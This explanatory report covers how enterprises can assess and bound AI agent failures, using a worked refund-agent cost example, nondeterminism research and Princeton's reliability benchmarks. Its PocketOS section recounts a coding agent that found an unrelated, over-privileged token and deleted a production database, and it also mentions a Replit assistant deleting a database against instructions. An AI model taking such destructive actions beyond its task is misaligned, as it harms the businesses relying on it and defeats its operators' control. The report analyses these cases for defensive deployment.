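# Predictable AI failure modes: when enterprises need them and how to assess them before integration

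## What a failure mode is and what makes it predictable

A failure mode is a distinct way a system fails. A pump can leak, seize or run too slowly; a program can crash, hang or return a wrong number. Engineers list these modes before they install a system, because each one does different damage and needs different protection. Businesses now face the same task with artificial intelligence, and some of them use agents. An agent is a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text) connected to software tools so that it can take a series of actions towards a goal. The organisation that uses the agent, usually without having trained the model, is its deployer. A deployer that gives an agent access to payments, customer records or production systems takes on the agent's failure modes. It may want failures to be rare or predictable, and an agent can have either property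 without the other.

In this invented example, a retailer's agent handles 10,000 refund requests a month. The agent reads the customer's message, looks up the order, decides whether a refund is due and, if so, pays it. It decides 5% of requests wrongly, and each error loses $80 on average, so its 500 errors a month cost $40,000. Having staff review every case, at $4 each, would also cost $40,000 a month. In rare cases the agent does something much worse, such as exposing customer data, and each such failure costs $20,000. Two of them in a month would cost as much as all the ordinary errors.

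### Faults, errors and failures

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives definitions of failure, error and fault that came out of work a joint committee of computing societies began in 1980. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the established or supposed cause of an error.

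Suppose the retailer has shortened its return window from 60 days to 30 but has left the old policy page among the documents that the agent searches. The old page is a fault, which has no effect until a request leads the agent to retrieve it. The wrong return window in the agent's working text is then an error. If the customer bought the item 20 days ago, the error does no damage because the refund is due under either policy. If the customer bought it 45 days ago, the agent pays a refund that the retailer doesn't owe, which is a failure. With language models, this chain is often harder to trace because the fault may lie in billions of learned numbers rather than in a page that someone can delete, so deployers mostly have to work from the failures, which they can see.

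A system provides correct service when it does what it is for, which may differ from what its specification states. Avižienis and colleagues allow that a system can fully meet its specification and still fail because the specification omitted something, and that people may recognise such a failure only after it has happened. This is common with agents because nobody can write instructions for every request. The definition also has to cover how a system reaches its results. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, include unacceptable processes such as unauthorised actions and privacy breaches, so a refund agent that reaches the right amount by opening other customers' orders has failed. They count it as reliable behaviour when a system detects that its reasoning lacks support and hands the case to a person. That seems right up to a point, but an agent that handed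 over every request would never fail, and the retailer would again be paying $40,000 for review. They also class a correct answer after invalid reasoning as a failure, which is harder to apply. A deployer can check a logged action against a list of permissions, but they acknowledge that the reasoning a model writes out may not be the process that produced its answer.

Failure modes differ in several ways. A service can deliver the wrong content, respond at the wrong time, or stop altogether. The system may signal the failure or not. Users may all see the same wrong result or see different ones. The harm ranges from minor, when it is about as large as the benefit of correct service, to catastrophic, when it is orders of magnitude larger. The retailer's $20,000 data exposure was far more severe than its $80 error.

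*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) follows standard risk management in treating a failure mode as an answer to the question "What could happen?" A risk also includes how probable the failure is and how severe its consequences are. For example, "the agent pays a refund that is not due" is a failure mode. To state the risk, the retailer also needs to know how often this happens and what it costs each time.

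### Four things that can be predictable

People who call an agent's failures predictable may mean that they know what kinds of failure to expect, how often they will happen, how severe they can get, or which cases will fail.

The rate of failure and the cases in which it occurs are the easiest to confuse. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) observes that accuracy cannot distinguish an agent that fails on specific tasks from one that fails at random just as often. If the refund agent gets every request involving a gift card wrong and every other request right, and gift cards make up 5% of requests, staff could take over those 500 cases for $2,000 a month and remove the whole $40,000 loss. An agent with a 5% chance of error on every request has the same 95% accuracy, but any 500 requests that staff choose to review will contain about 25 errors,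 worth $2,000, so the review saves no more than it costs.

Knowing which cases fail is not enough to predict the error rate, either. If gift cards rose to 10% of requests after Christmas, the error rate would double, even though the retailer could still identify every request that would fail. To predict the rate, the retailer also needs the operational profile, which is the kinds of case the system will handle in use and the share of each.

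Knowing how often the agent errs is also separate from knowing what kinds of error it makes. The retailer's accountants might find that one decision in twenty was wrong, month after month, before anyone had sorted the errors into kinds. A steady total can even hide a change, if wrongful refusals fall while payments to fraudsters rise. Conversely, on the day the retailer installs the agent, experienced staff could list most of the ways a refund goes wrong without knowing how often each would occur.

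A limit on severity requires the least knowledge of the agent, because something outside the agent can enforce it. If the payment system rejects any refund above $200, no single refund can cost more than that, even through a failure that nobody imagined. The retailer also needs a cap on the total, because ten thousand refunds of $200 come to $2 million. Neither cap protects customer data, so the retailer also has to restrict what the agent can read.

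Even careful researchers switch between these senses of "predictability". Rabanser and colleagues treat consistency, predictability and bounded severity as separate dimensions. They measure predictability by whether an agent's stated confidence matches how often it succeeds and distinguishes its successes from its failures, so their measure concerns which cases will fail. Yet one precedent they give for it, the practice in nuclear regulation of modelling thousands of possible failure modes, concerns what kinds of failure can occur. A deployer might well want to predict both, but would need separate evidence for each.

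### Failure semantics

Some kinds of failure are much easier to build around than others. Designers of distributed systems, in which many computers cooperate over a network, therefore specify how a component may fail, which they call its failure semantics, as well as what it does when it works. A component that can only crash, meaning it stops and stays stopped, is the easiest to handle. One that sometimes omits a reply is a little harder, and one whose replies may come late is harder still. The hardest to handle is a component that can do anything, including return a wrong value that looks right.

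A program that requests records from a server needs different safeguards depending on how the server can fail. If the server can only omit replies, the program can wait out the longest possible delay and ask again. If replies can also be late, the program has to number its requests so that it can discard an old answer that arrives after a new request. If replies can be wrong, neither waiting nor numbering helps, and the program must check the content. Wrong replies also require more redundancy than missing ones. Two independent disks are enough to survive one that returns nothing, but surviving one that returns false data takes three disks and a majority vote. In general, tolerating k failed copies takes k + 1 copies if failed copies can only return nothing, and 2k + 1 if they can return any value.

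Designers can often convert one kind of failure into another that is easier to handle. A network link may corrupt messages, but if the receiver checks an error-detecting code and discards the damaged ones, the rest of the system only has to handle missing messages. Avižienis and colleagues call a system fail-controlled if it fails only in the modes its specification describes and only to an acceptable extent, and fail-safe if its failures are, to an acceptable extent, all minor. The qualification about extent matters because no component is certain to fail only in the permitted modes. The designer needs the chance of any other failure to be small enough for the intended use.

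A language model belongs near the inconvenient end of this scale. It can produce any text, and it presents a wrong refund decision in the same format and confident tone as a right one, without signalling an error. Running three copies and taking a vote helps less than the disk arithmetic suggests, because that arithmetic assumes independent failures and copies of one model share whatever it learned wrongly. To handle design faults that show up reliably, Avižienis and colleagues recommend redundant channels with separate designs, since identical channels will fail together.

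The software around the model can give the agent as a whole better failure semantics than the model has. A validator can reject a malformed reply, and a rule that compares each refund with the order total can hold an excessive payment for a person to review. Holding the payment is a safe state, a condition the system can fall back to without harm. Checks on format and amount will still pass a plausible mistake, such as a $60 refund on a $60 order for goods the customer never sent back. Only independent evidence, like the warehouse's record of returned parcels, can expose that mistake.

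### Why the same request can fail once and succeed the next time

Conventional software computes the same result when given the same input and internal state. Its failures therefore tend to repeat, and a tester who has reproduced one can repair the fault and confirm the repair. But Avižienis and colleagues hold that most faults left in large, complex software are elusive, meaning that they depend on rare combinations of internal state and outside requests. The resulting failures seem random because the tester has not controlled all the conditions that trigger them. Language models usually also vary their output by design.

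The model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. It gives every candidate token i a score zᵢ, and a decoder turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is a setting called temperature. The decoder then draws the next token at random with these probabilities. Suppose a refund depends on a single token, "approve" scores one point higher than "refuse", and all other tokens have negligible probability. At a temperature of 1 the agent refuses in about 27% of runs, and at 0.5 in about 12%. At zero the decoder picks the token with the highest score, so the agent always approves.

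Real agents write and act at some length before they decide, so small differences between runs have time to grow. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes this in a customer-support agent much like the retailer's. Given the same message, the agent may ask a clarifying question in one run, check the account first in another, and recommend escalation in a third. Each action returns different information, which the model then reads at the next step. Fixing the random seed makes the draws repeatable, but only if everything else stays the same. Runs can still differ because the agent retrieves different documents, a tool times out, or the order database has changed.

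Setting the temperature to zero removes the random draw, but the output can still vary. Computers round as they add, so the order of addition affects the sum. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. According to *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, the main cause of the variation is that servers group requests from many users into batches of different sizes. The fastest routine for one batch size adds numbers in a different order from the fastest routine for another, so the answer to a refund request can depend on how busy the provider's server is. This differs from the common explanation that parallel processor cores finish in a different order each time. In the company's test, 1,000 identical requests to a large Qwen model at temperature zero produced 80 different texts. Routines that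 add in the same order at every batch size made all 1,000 identical, but they were slower. In a separate timing run on a smaller model, they increased the time from 26 seconds to 42.

Those 80 texts do not necessarily represent 80 different outcomes. The request was for an account of the physicist Richard Feynman, and the responses first differed on his birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Both are true. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that at temperature zero, gpt-4o-mini gave a different output about a quarter of the time and llama3.1-8b less than a tenth of the time. Both are small, older models, and a changed output may still carry the same decision. The numerical effects also persist at higher temperatures because they shift the token probabilities themselves, as *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) points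 out.

If a deployer could remove all this variation, the agent's failures would be repeatable but not necessarily foreseeable. A fully deterministic refund agent might make its 500 mistakes on requests with nothing visible in common. The retailer could replay any of them and get the same wrong answer, which would help an investigation, but it still wouldn't know which of next month's requests would go wrong. Random failures, on the other hand, can add up to a very steady rate. If each of 10,000 monthly requests had an independent one-in-twenty chance of error, the number of errors would fall between about 457 and 543 in 19 months out of 20. This steadiness depends on the errors being independent and the chance of error staying the same. Providers can break both conditions at once by changing the model, and *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that they may silently put a new version behind the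 same name. Every later refund decision would then come from a system that the retailer had not measured.

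## When an enterprise needs predictable failures and when an error rate is enough

Suppose the retailer trusts its measurements showing that its refund agent gets one request in twenty wrong, at an average loss of $80 per error. With those two numbers, the retailer can set a budget and compare the agent with the staff who used to do the work. It needs to know more about the errors only if it could act on that information.

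The retailer can often guard against failures it knows to expect. If it knows that the agent sometimes pays for goods that customers never sent back, it can make the payment system look for the parcel in the warehouse's records first. If it knows which requests are likely to go wrong, it can route them to staff. If it knows how often the agent fails and at what cost, it can budget for the loss. And if it knows that the agent sometimes stops answering, it can, for instance, set up a queue that passes any unanswered request to a person after ten minutes. The overall error rate helps only with the budgeting, because it doesn't show where to put a check or what the check should look for.

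Rabanser and colleagues go further, preferring a system whose failures are expected to one whose failures are rare but come without warning. The refund example shows how to work out when that preference is worthwhile.

### What it is worth to know which refunds will fail

Assume for now that a reviewer catches every error in the cases they see. Let f be the share of requests that go to reviewers, s the share of all errors that those requests contain, and L the loss per error in dollars. With 10,000 requests a month, 500 errors and a review cost of $4 a case, the monthly cost is:

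cost = 10,000 × 4 × f + 500 × L × (1 − s)

The first term is the cost of review, and the second is the loss from errors that nobody reviewed. At $80 an error, no review and full review each cost $40,000, as before. If staff review a random 20% of requests, the reviews cost $8,000 and catch 100 errors. The other 400 errors cost $32,000, so the total is again $40,000. Any random share gives the same total because, with these invented figures, the expected loss from an unreviewed request is $4 (5% of $80), which is also the cost of a review.

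Now suppose that a warning signal, such as the agent's stated confidence, flags 20% of requests, and that these contain 80% of the errors. Staff do the same work for the same $8,000 but catch 400 errors. The remaining 100 cost $8,000, so the total falls to $16,000. The agent still decides 5% of requests wrongly, so the $24,000 saved is the value of knowing which requests it is likely to get wrong. The retailer would have to test whether a real flag performs this well before counting on the savings.

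A lower error rate could save as much. With no flag and no review, an agent that erred on 2% of requests would cost $16,000 and one that erred on 1% would cost $8,000, even if nobody could foresee any of the mistakes. So the preference for expected failures over rare ones does not always hold. It makes more sense where a rare failure is also severe, as in the aviation and nuclear industries from which Rabanser and colleagues draw it.

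The value of the flag also depends on what an error costs. The following table keeps everything else in the example the same.

| Loss per error | No review | Random 20% | Flagged 20% | Full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $5,000 | $12,000 | $9,000 | $40,000 |
| $20 | $10,000 | $16,000 | $10,000 | $40,000 |
| $80 | $40,000 | $40,000 | $16,000 | $40,000 |
| $320 | $160,000 | $136,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
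| $1,000 | $500,000 | $408,000 | $108,000 | $40,000 |

Reviewing the flagged cases is the cheapest choice only when an error costs between $20 and $320. A case is worth reviewing when its chance of error, multiplied by the cost of an error, exceeds the cost of the review, which is $4 here. One flagged request in five is wrong, so if an error costs less than $20, the retailer should review nothing. The 8,000 requests without a flag contain 100 errors, a rate of 1.25%, so if an error costs more than $320, the retailer should review everything. A flag is useful if it separates the cases worth reviewing from the rest.

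A better flag would raise the upper limit. If the flagged 20% of cases contained 99% of the errors, reviewing only those cases would remain the cheapest option until an error cost $6,400. When errors are expensive, the retailer therefore needs a much more accurate forecast of which cases will fail. Without one, it has to check every case or not use the agent for this work.

Real reviewers miss things, though. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) compares how well people, a language model and the two together judged whether one business agent had completed its task. Against independently reviewed labels, people alone were right 67.9% of the time, the model alone 75.6%, and the two together 82.1%. The precision and recall reported for people alone imply that they recognised only about 65% of the failed tasks. The comparison has no confidence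 intervals, and judging a whole conversation may well be harder than checking a refund.

If the retailer's reviewers also caught only 65% of the errors in what they reviewed, full review would cost $54,000 a month at $80 an error, more than no review. Reviewing only the flagged 20% would cost $27,200. Weak review therefore reduces the value of the flag from $24,000 to $12,800, but it adds even more to the cost of full review.

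### When the average is enough

At $10 an error, the retailer's best policy is to accept the agent's mistakes and pay for them. It doesn't need to know which requests will fail, because it handles many requests, each mistake is small, and the total cost of errors hardly changes from month to month. Many business tasks are like this. If a support agent files a message in the wrong folder, someone can move it in a minute, and predicting which messages will be misfiled would take more work than moving them.

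Errors that can be reversed are much like errors that cost little. If the agent wrongly refuses a refund and the customer complains, staff can pay it the next day, and the retailer loses only the time spent on the complaint and perhaps some goodwill. This works only if the person harmed by the error notices it and can object. When the agent refunds too much, the retailer is the one harmed, and the customer may not report the error.

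Where a check is very cheap, the deployer can run it on every case and again doesn't need a forecast. The retailer's payment system, for example, can compare each refund with the order total for a fraction of a cent and find every refund that exceeds the total.

Companies can't predict which refunds a human clerk will get wrong, and they manage that risk with spending limits, spot checks and a complaints desk. They would gain little by demanding more predictability from an agent that does the same job with the same limits, so being unable to foresee its individual errors is a weak reason to reject it.

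The comparison is imperfect, however, because one model decides all of the agent's requests, whereas twenty clerks have different habits and their mistakes partly cancel out. If the model has learned something wrong about warranties, it may apply the mistake to every warranty claim until somebody notices. An agent's error rate can jump from 5% to a much higher rate overnight, which is unlikely with twenty clerks who have the same average. An average error rate is therefore enough for an agent only as long as the deployer keeps measuring it.

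An average also doesn't help much with rare, expensive failures. Suppose the retailer's $20,000 data exposures happen once a month on average, independently of one another. They add $2 to the expected cost of each request, half as much as the ordinary errors add. But about 37% of months would pass without an exposure, and about 8% would bring three or more, at a cost of at least $60,000. A small retailer might not be able to absorb losses that a large one could. The retailer would also be slow to learn the rate, since it would have a 5% chance of seeing no exposures in its first three months. It would do better to limit what the agent can expose than to rely on an average it can barely estimate.

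### How firms manage without foresight

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, describe how companies with working agents handle these issues. Between April and November 2025, they interviewed the teams behind 20 agents, 14 in production and 6 in pilots, and ran a 47-question online survey of people who build agents. They received 306 survey responses and kept the 86 about systems in production or pilot use. Respondents could skip questions, so some of the percentages are based on far fewer than 86 answers.

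Most of these companies limit how far their agents can act on their own. Of 60 respondents, 68% reported that their agent takes no more than about ten steps before a person intervenes, and 47% reported fewer than five. Among the interviewed teams, 16 of 20 had fixed the sequence of tasks in advance. For example, one agent that helps clinicians obtain insurance approval always looks up the patient's coverage, reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, and then identifies risks. Only one team let its agent explore freely, in a sandbox isolated from the company's live systems.

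Several teams limit the severity of a failure by limiting the agent's access. One team's agents have read-only access to the production systems whose faults they investigate, so they write reports and engineers decide what to change. Other teams test an agent's changes in a sandbox before they reach production, or give the agent the same permissions as the employee using it. About half of the surveyed systems serve the company's own staff. Interviewees explained that errors have less serious consequences there and that experts are close at hand.

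Some teams also try to predict which cases will fail. Every interviewed team that used a language model to grade its agent's work also used human reviewers. The grading model scored its confidence in each response, and experts checked the low-confidence responses and a random sample of the rest. This combines the flagged review from the refund example with a random sample. The random sample saved nothing in the refund arithmetic, but it shows how many errors the flag misses, a benefit the arithmetic leaves out.

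The companies were much weaker at measuring error rates. Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no formal benchmark (a set of tasks with known correct answers) and relied on user feedback, monitoring and comparisons between versions in live use. Of 31 survey respondents who described how they evaluate their agents, 74% used people to check the outputs. Quick automatic checks were rare outside programming, where a team can compile the code and run tests. A team using an AI agent for insurance might learn of a mistake only when it caused a financial loss or delayed a patient's approval. Many of these firms therefore had neither a forecast of which cases would fail nor a well-measured average error rate, and relied on people and restricted permissions instead.

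That doesn't prove that restrictions make agents succeed, because Pan and colleagues studied systems that had reached at least a pilot, and abandoned projects may have had the same restrictions. They recruited largely through their own professional networks and events for agent builders, mostly in the Americas. They ask readers to treat the figures as qualitative evidence rather than estimates for all companies. Models have improved since late 2025, and firms may now allow longer runs.

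Relying on people also has drawbacks. Rabanser and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, asked more than 80,000 people worldwide about AI. Their most common concern was unreliability, which included the burden of checking the AI's output.

### Whether autonomy raises the requirement

Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent needs to be more reliable the more autonomy it has. A person who approves each output before it takes effect can catch failures, and the researchers attribute the wide adoption of coding assistants, despite their imperfect reliability, to this arrangement. When the agent's output is the final action, nobody can catch a failure before it takes effect. In their view, an agent that succeeds at 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it acts without review.

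The refund example supports this only in part. Autonomy removes the reviewer, which matters a great deal at $1,000 an error but hardly at all at $10. At $10, a fully autonomous agent would be the best choice even if its errors were unforeseeable. Autonomy raises the need for predictable failures only when the agent's actions are expensive or irreversible.

Coding assistants are also an awkward example, because programmers don't rely only on their own judgement for protection. Compilers and automated tests check the code with little effort, and version-control software lets a team restore earlier versions. Coding assistants may have spread as much because their work is easy to check and undo as because humans approve it, and their popularity alone can't show how much each factor contributed. A company that relied on human approval alone, in a field without tests or an undo, might get much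 less protection than programmers do.

A person in the loop can also fail to catch an agent's mistakes. ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took for an AI agent to wipe* recalls a breach at Meta, which the outlet had reported in March 2026. An engineer followed an agent's advice without questioning it and exposed user data to unauthorised colleagues. The agent had only given advice, so it formally had no autonomy, but an agent has a lot of autonomy in practice when an engineer accepts its every suggestion.

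It can even be unclear whether an agent is autonomous. A programmer may read every line a coding assistant writes before adding it to the product, but many assistants also run commands as they work, and these take effect immediately. The most widely reported agent failure of April 2026 began with such a command.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use for reservations, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026, the date given in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, a coding agent deleted PocketOS's production database, which the cloud company Railway hosted. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, and Railway have each published an account.

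Crane writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was doing routine work in the staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing, when it hit a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume on Railway. To do this, it searched for an access token, which works like a password for programs, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and he says he had no idea it could also delete production data. The agent sent one request, and Railway deleted the volume within nine seconds without requiring confirmation. Crane says the backups were also lost because Railway kept them on the same volume, and the newest copy he could restore was three months old.

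The next day, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars from rental businesses that had no record of them. Crane restored the old copy and spent the day helping the businesses reconstruct later bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, he wrote, Railway still couldn't say whether it could recover the data. It eventually did, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) quotes Crane's 27 April announcement of the recovery.

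Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab confirms that the agent found a token on the user's machine and sent a valid request, which Railway's system carried out as it would for any automated script. He also concedes that the token had the widest access possible and that Railway's process for creating tokens didn't make it obvious which scope to choose.

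The two accounts conflict. Crane claims that customers cannot restrict a Railway token by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab lists tokens limited to one workspace or one project, and says that customers can narrow a project token to a single environment. Crane also believed that the backups were gone, but Abdelwahab writes that Railway keeps separate off-site copies for disasters and that the deletion only made the customer's backups look unavailable. The recovery shows that a usable copy did survive, though Crane could not reach it himself and wrote his post before Railway had found it. Both sides have an interest in how the incident is judged, because Crane had contacted lawyers and Railway sells hosting. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

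Much of the press coverage dwelt on the agent's "confession". When Crane asked why it had deleted the volume, the agent listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. That text is poor evidence of the cause, because a model answers such a question by generating a plausible explanation from the conversation so far, and could produce a fluent apology whatever had caused the deletion. The logged request is better evidence because it records what the agent did. To find out why the agent did it, an investigator would have to rerun the task many times, changing one condition at a time.

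Darren Guccione, the head of the security company Keeper Security, told ITPro that the deletion was a "predictable outcome" of how companies deploy agents. He is right about the kind of failure. Rabanser and colleagues mention an earlier case in which an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it, so by April 2026 any deployer of a coding agent could have foreseen this type of failure. But nobody could have said how often it would happen, or that it would happen during a routine job on a Friday afternoon. A low average error rate would not have helped PocketOS, since the agent could have completed thousands of tasks correctly before this one.

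PocketOS needed a limit on how much damage a failure could do. A token that could change only domains would have prevented the deletion, regardless of why the agent attempted it. Cursor's built-in instructions and PocketOS's project rules were supposed to prevent destructive commands, but as Crane writes, these are "advisory, not enforcing". He wants the systems that an agent calls to do the enforcing.

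Railway's own remedy was to give customers 48 hours to undo deletions requested by programs, which had previously taken effect immediately. Its dashboard already allowed 48 hours. Abdelwahab explains how the delay works in the dashboard in *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*. The system marks the volume with a deletion time and emails the administrators. If someone cancels within 48 hours, the system restores the volume. Otherwise, it permanently destroys the data.

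Here, the ability to reverse a failure replaces the need to predict it. Railway no longer has to know which agent will delete the wrong volume, or when, or why, as long as a person notices within two days. The retailer could add a similar safeguard to its refund agent by holding each payment for a day, though this would slow refunds. A delay helps only if somebody is checking for errors, and it cannot help recover customer data that an agent has already sent to a stranger.

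On 1 May 2026, a week after the deletion, six government cyber-security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published similar advice (CISA, 2026). *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026) tells organisations to anticipate what could go wrong and to consider lower-risk alternatives to an agent, including dropping a low-value process altogether. According to a law firm's summary, A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems*, it also advises them to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency until security practices and evaluation methods mature.

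An organisation can follow both pieces of advice by listing the kinds of failure it expects without relying on predictions of when they will occur. The agencies recommend starting with low-risk tasks and keeping people in charge of irreversible or high-impact actions, which is roughly what the companies in Pan and colleagues' study were already doing.

### Which sense of predictability each condition calls for

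A deployer has to consider these conditions together. An irreversible action matters little if it costs $10, and one with severe consequences matters less if a person with the time and knowledge to judge it must approve it first.

| Condition | An average error rate is enough when | Otherwise the deployer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | Staff can notice and undo an error before it does lasting harm | The kinds of failure that nobody can undo, and a severity limit on each |
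| Cost of checking | A check is cheap enough to apply to every case, or costs more than it would save on even the riskiest ones | A forecast of which cases are likely to fail, so that reviewers see those |
| Severity | Each loss is small and has a firm ceiling | A severity limit that holds even for failures nobody imagined |
| Volume | There are many cases, errors are largely independent and the rate stays steady | With few cases, the kinds of failure and a severity limit; with many, early warning that the rate has changed |
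| Autonomy | A competent person checks each action before it takes effect, or the agent can take only cheap, reversible actions alone | A severity limit on everything the agent can do alone, and a forecast of which cases it should hand over |

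## What is known about how current AI systems fail

Deployers can consult existing test results before testing an agent themselves, but many of these results report accuracy from a single run of each task, which can make an agent look more dependable than it is. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) cites τ-bench, a 2024 test of customer-service agents, as evidence that agents with a 60% success rate on single attempts may show only 25% consistency over several attempts. A customer who sent the same request twice to a refund agent this inconsistent could easily get two different answers.

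### The Princeton reliability study

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University set out to measure what a single run misses. The final version of their study, in the 2026 proceedings of the machine-learning conference ICML, covers 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released over about 24 months. The oldest include GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, and the newest include GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7.

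Each model attempted tasks from two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. In the 165 GAIA tasks, an assistant browses the web, reads files and reasons through several steps to a short answer that a program can check. In the τ-bench tasks, an airline customer service agent talks to a simulated customer, consults a database, and issues refunds or changes bookings. The evaluation included only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors, such as wrong answer keys, in the other 24.

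The team designed the study to run every task five times. They set the temperature to zero where a model allowed it, so that differences between runs would not come from random sampling. They also had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, write five rewordings of each task. In separate rounds, they injected faults such as failed logins and broken tool calls with a probability of 20%, and changed details of the tools such as field names and date formats. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o then checked the records of the runs for broken rules and rated the severity of errors.

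An earlier preprint of the study is still in circulation, and its consistency figures are too low. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* explains that the original calculation gave an agent no credit for any task on which its runs disagreed, even if four out of five agreed. The team also found that agents could reach GAIA's answers in three ways, including by looking them up on websites that hosted copies. A missing software component had made the agents fail every task that involved a particular type of spreadsheet. The results below come from the corrected version.

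### What changes when an agent repeats a task

The study's score for outcome consistency is 1 for a task that an agent always passes or always fails, and 0 for one that it passes half the time. Averaged over both benchmarks, the 15 agents scored between 0.55 and 0.87. An agent that got the same result every time on three-quarters of its tasks, and in four out of five runs on the rest, would score 0.84, so even the best agents got inconsistent results on a considerable share of tasks.

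Across runs, agents were more consistent in the kinds of action they took (0.77 to 0.90) than in the order they took them (0.58 to 0.78). Order can matter a good deal. A refund agent that pays before checking for the returned parcel may lose the money, even though it takes the same two actions as one that checks first. The amount of computation also varied between runs, especially on GAIA, which makes running costs harder to budget.

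Three of the tracker's pages, Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, give detailed results for one old model and two newer ones. Higher figures are better in every row of this table.

| Measure on τ-bench | Claude 3 Haiku | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.761 | 0.795 | 0.829 |
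| Calibration | 0.329 | 0.728 | 0.890 |
| Discrimination | 0.411 | 0.567 | 0.720 |
| Share of accuracy kept after rewording | 1.000 | 0.872 | 1.000 |
| Share of runs with no broken rule | 35.9% | 94.9% | 93.6% |

These percentages fit three runs of each task rather than five. Three runs of 26 tasks make 78 attempts, and 62 successes out of 78 is 79.5%. Five runs would make 130 attempts, and no number of successes out of 130 rounds to 79.5%. The other percentages and the consistency scores also fit three runs.

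On that basis, GPT-5.2 failed 31 runs and GPT-5.5 failed 16, but the number of tasks with mixed results hardly changed, from six to five. Most of the improvement came from a drop in tasks the model failed every time, from seven or eight to two or three. If the retailer saw the same pattern after upgrading its agent, it would have about half as many wrong decisions but nearly as many requests whose outcome varied from run to run. These numbers are small, though, since a single task makes up almost 4% of the benchmark.

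Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid gains in accuracy have brought only small gains in reliability. Part of that gap comes from how they measure reliability. Their overall score averages consistency, predictability and robustness, and an agent that nearly always fails scores high on consistency. Across both benchmarks, Claude 3 Haiku has higher outcome consistency than GPT-5.5 (0.80 against 0.71), even though it is right about 17% of the time. The retailer would still be much better off with GPT-5.5. Robustness scores were also already near their maximum for many agents, so they had little room to rise.

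The Princeton researchers argue that reliability does not simply follow from capability in current agents. They agree that a perfect agent would be perfectly consistent, but current agents are far from perfect, and two with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. Their GAIA results support this. They report that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate there than the models they replaced but no more reliable.

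### Whether agents know when they are wrong

Agents have become much better at estimating how often they succeed. Calibration scores, averaged over both benchmarks, range from 0.36 for Claude 3 Haiku to 0.93. A score of 0.93 means the agent's stated confidence differed from its actual success rate by about 7 percentage points on average. Anthropic's recent models did particularly well.

Discrimination has improved less evenly. The discrimination score is the chance that an agent gave higher confidence to a randomly chosen success than to a randomly chosen failure, so guessing would score 0.5. The 15 agents scored between 0.54 and 0.75, and the most accurate agent, at 80% accuracy, scored only 0.54. A well-calibrated agent can still discriminate badly. For example, an agent that reports 80% confidence in every answer and is right on 80% of them is perfectly calibrated, but reviewers can't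 use its confidence to choose which cases to check.

The hypothetical warning flag in the refund example picked out 20% of requests, which contained 80% of the errors. That is a discrimination score of about 0.82 if ties count as half. None of the 15 agents scored that high on average, and the best score on GAIA was 0.80. Relying on an agent's own stated confidence would therefore probably save the retailer less than the $24,000 a month in the example.

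The evidence from τ-bench is mixed. Rabanser and colleagues write that discrimination on this benchmark has generally improved in recent models. But in describing their plots of accuracy against confidence, they write that most models' confidence scores carried no information about correctness, and they name only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 as modest exceptions. GPT-5.5's discrimination score of 0.72 is hard to reconcile with that description, though it is a rough estimate because all 16 of the model's failures came from seven or eight tasks.

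### Reworded requests and broken tools

Most agents lost little accuracy when their tools failed. On GAIA, 14 of the 15 kept at least 95% of their accuracy under the injected faults, though one lost more than a third. Changes in field names and data formats also did little harm. Both findings apply only to fairly mild disruptions, and the researchers note that they did not test larger changes such as a redesigned database or a new version of a company's software interface.

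Rewording the request lowered accuracy more. On Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, the agent with the highest overall reliability went from solving 68.5% of tasks to about 53% when the wording changed, keeping 77% of its accuracy. Other agents kept between 66% and all of theirs. On τ-bench, most of the leading models lost little accuracy.

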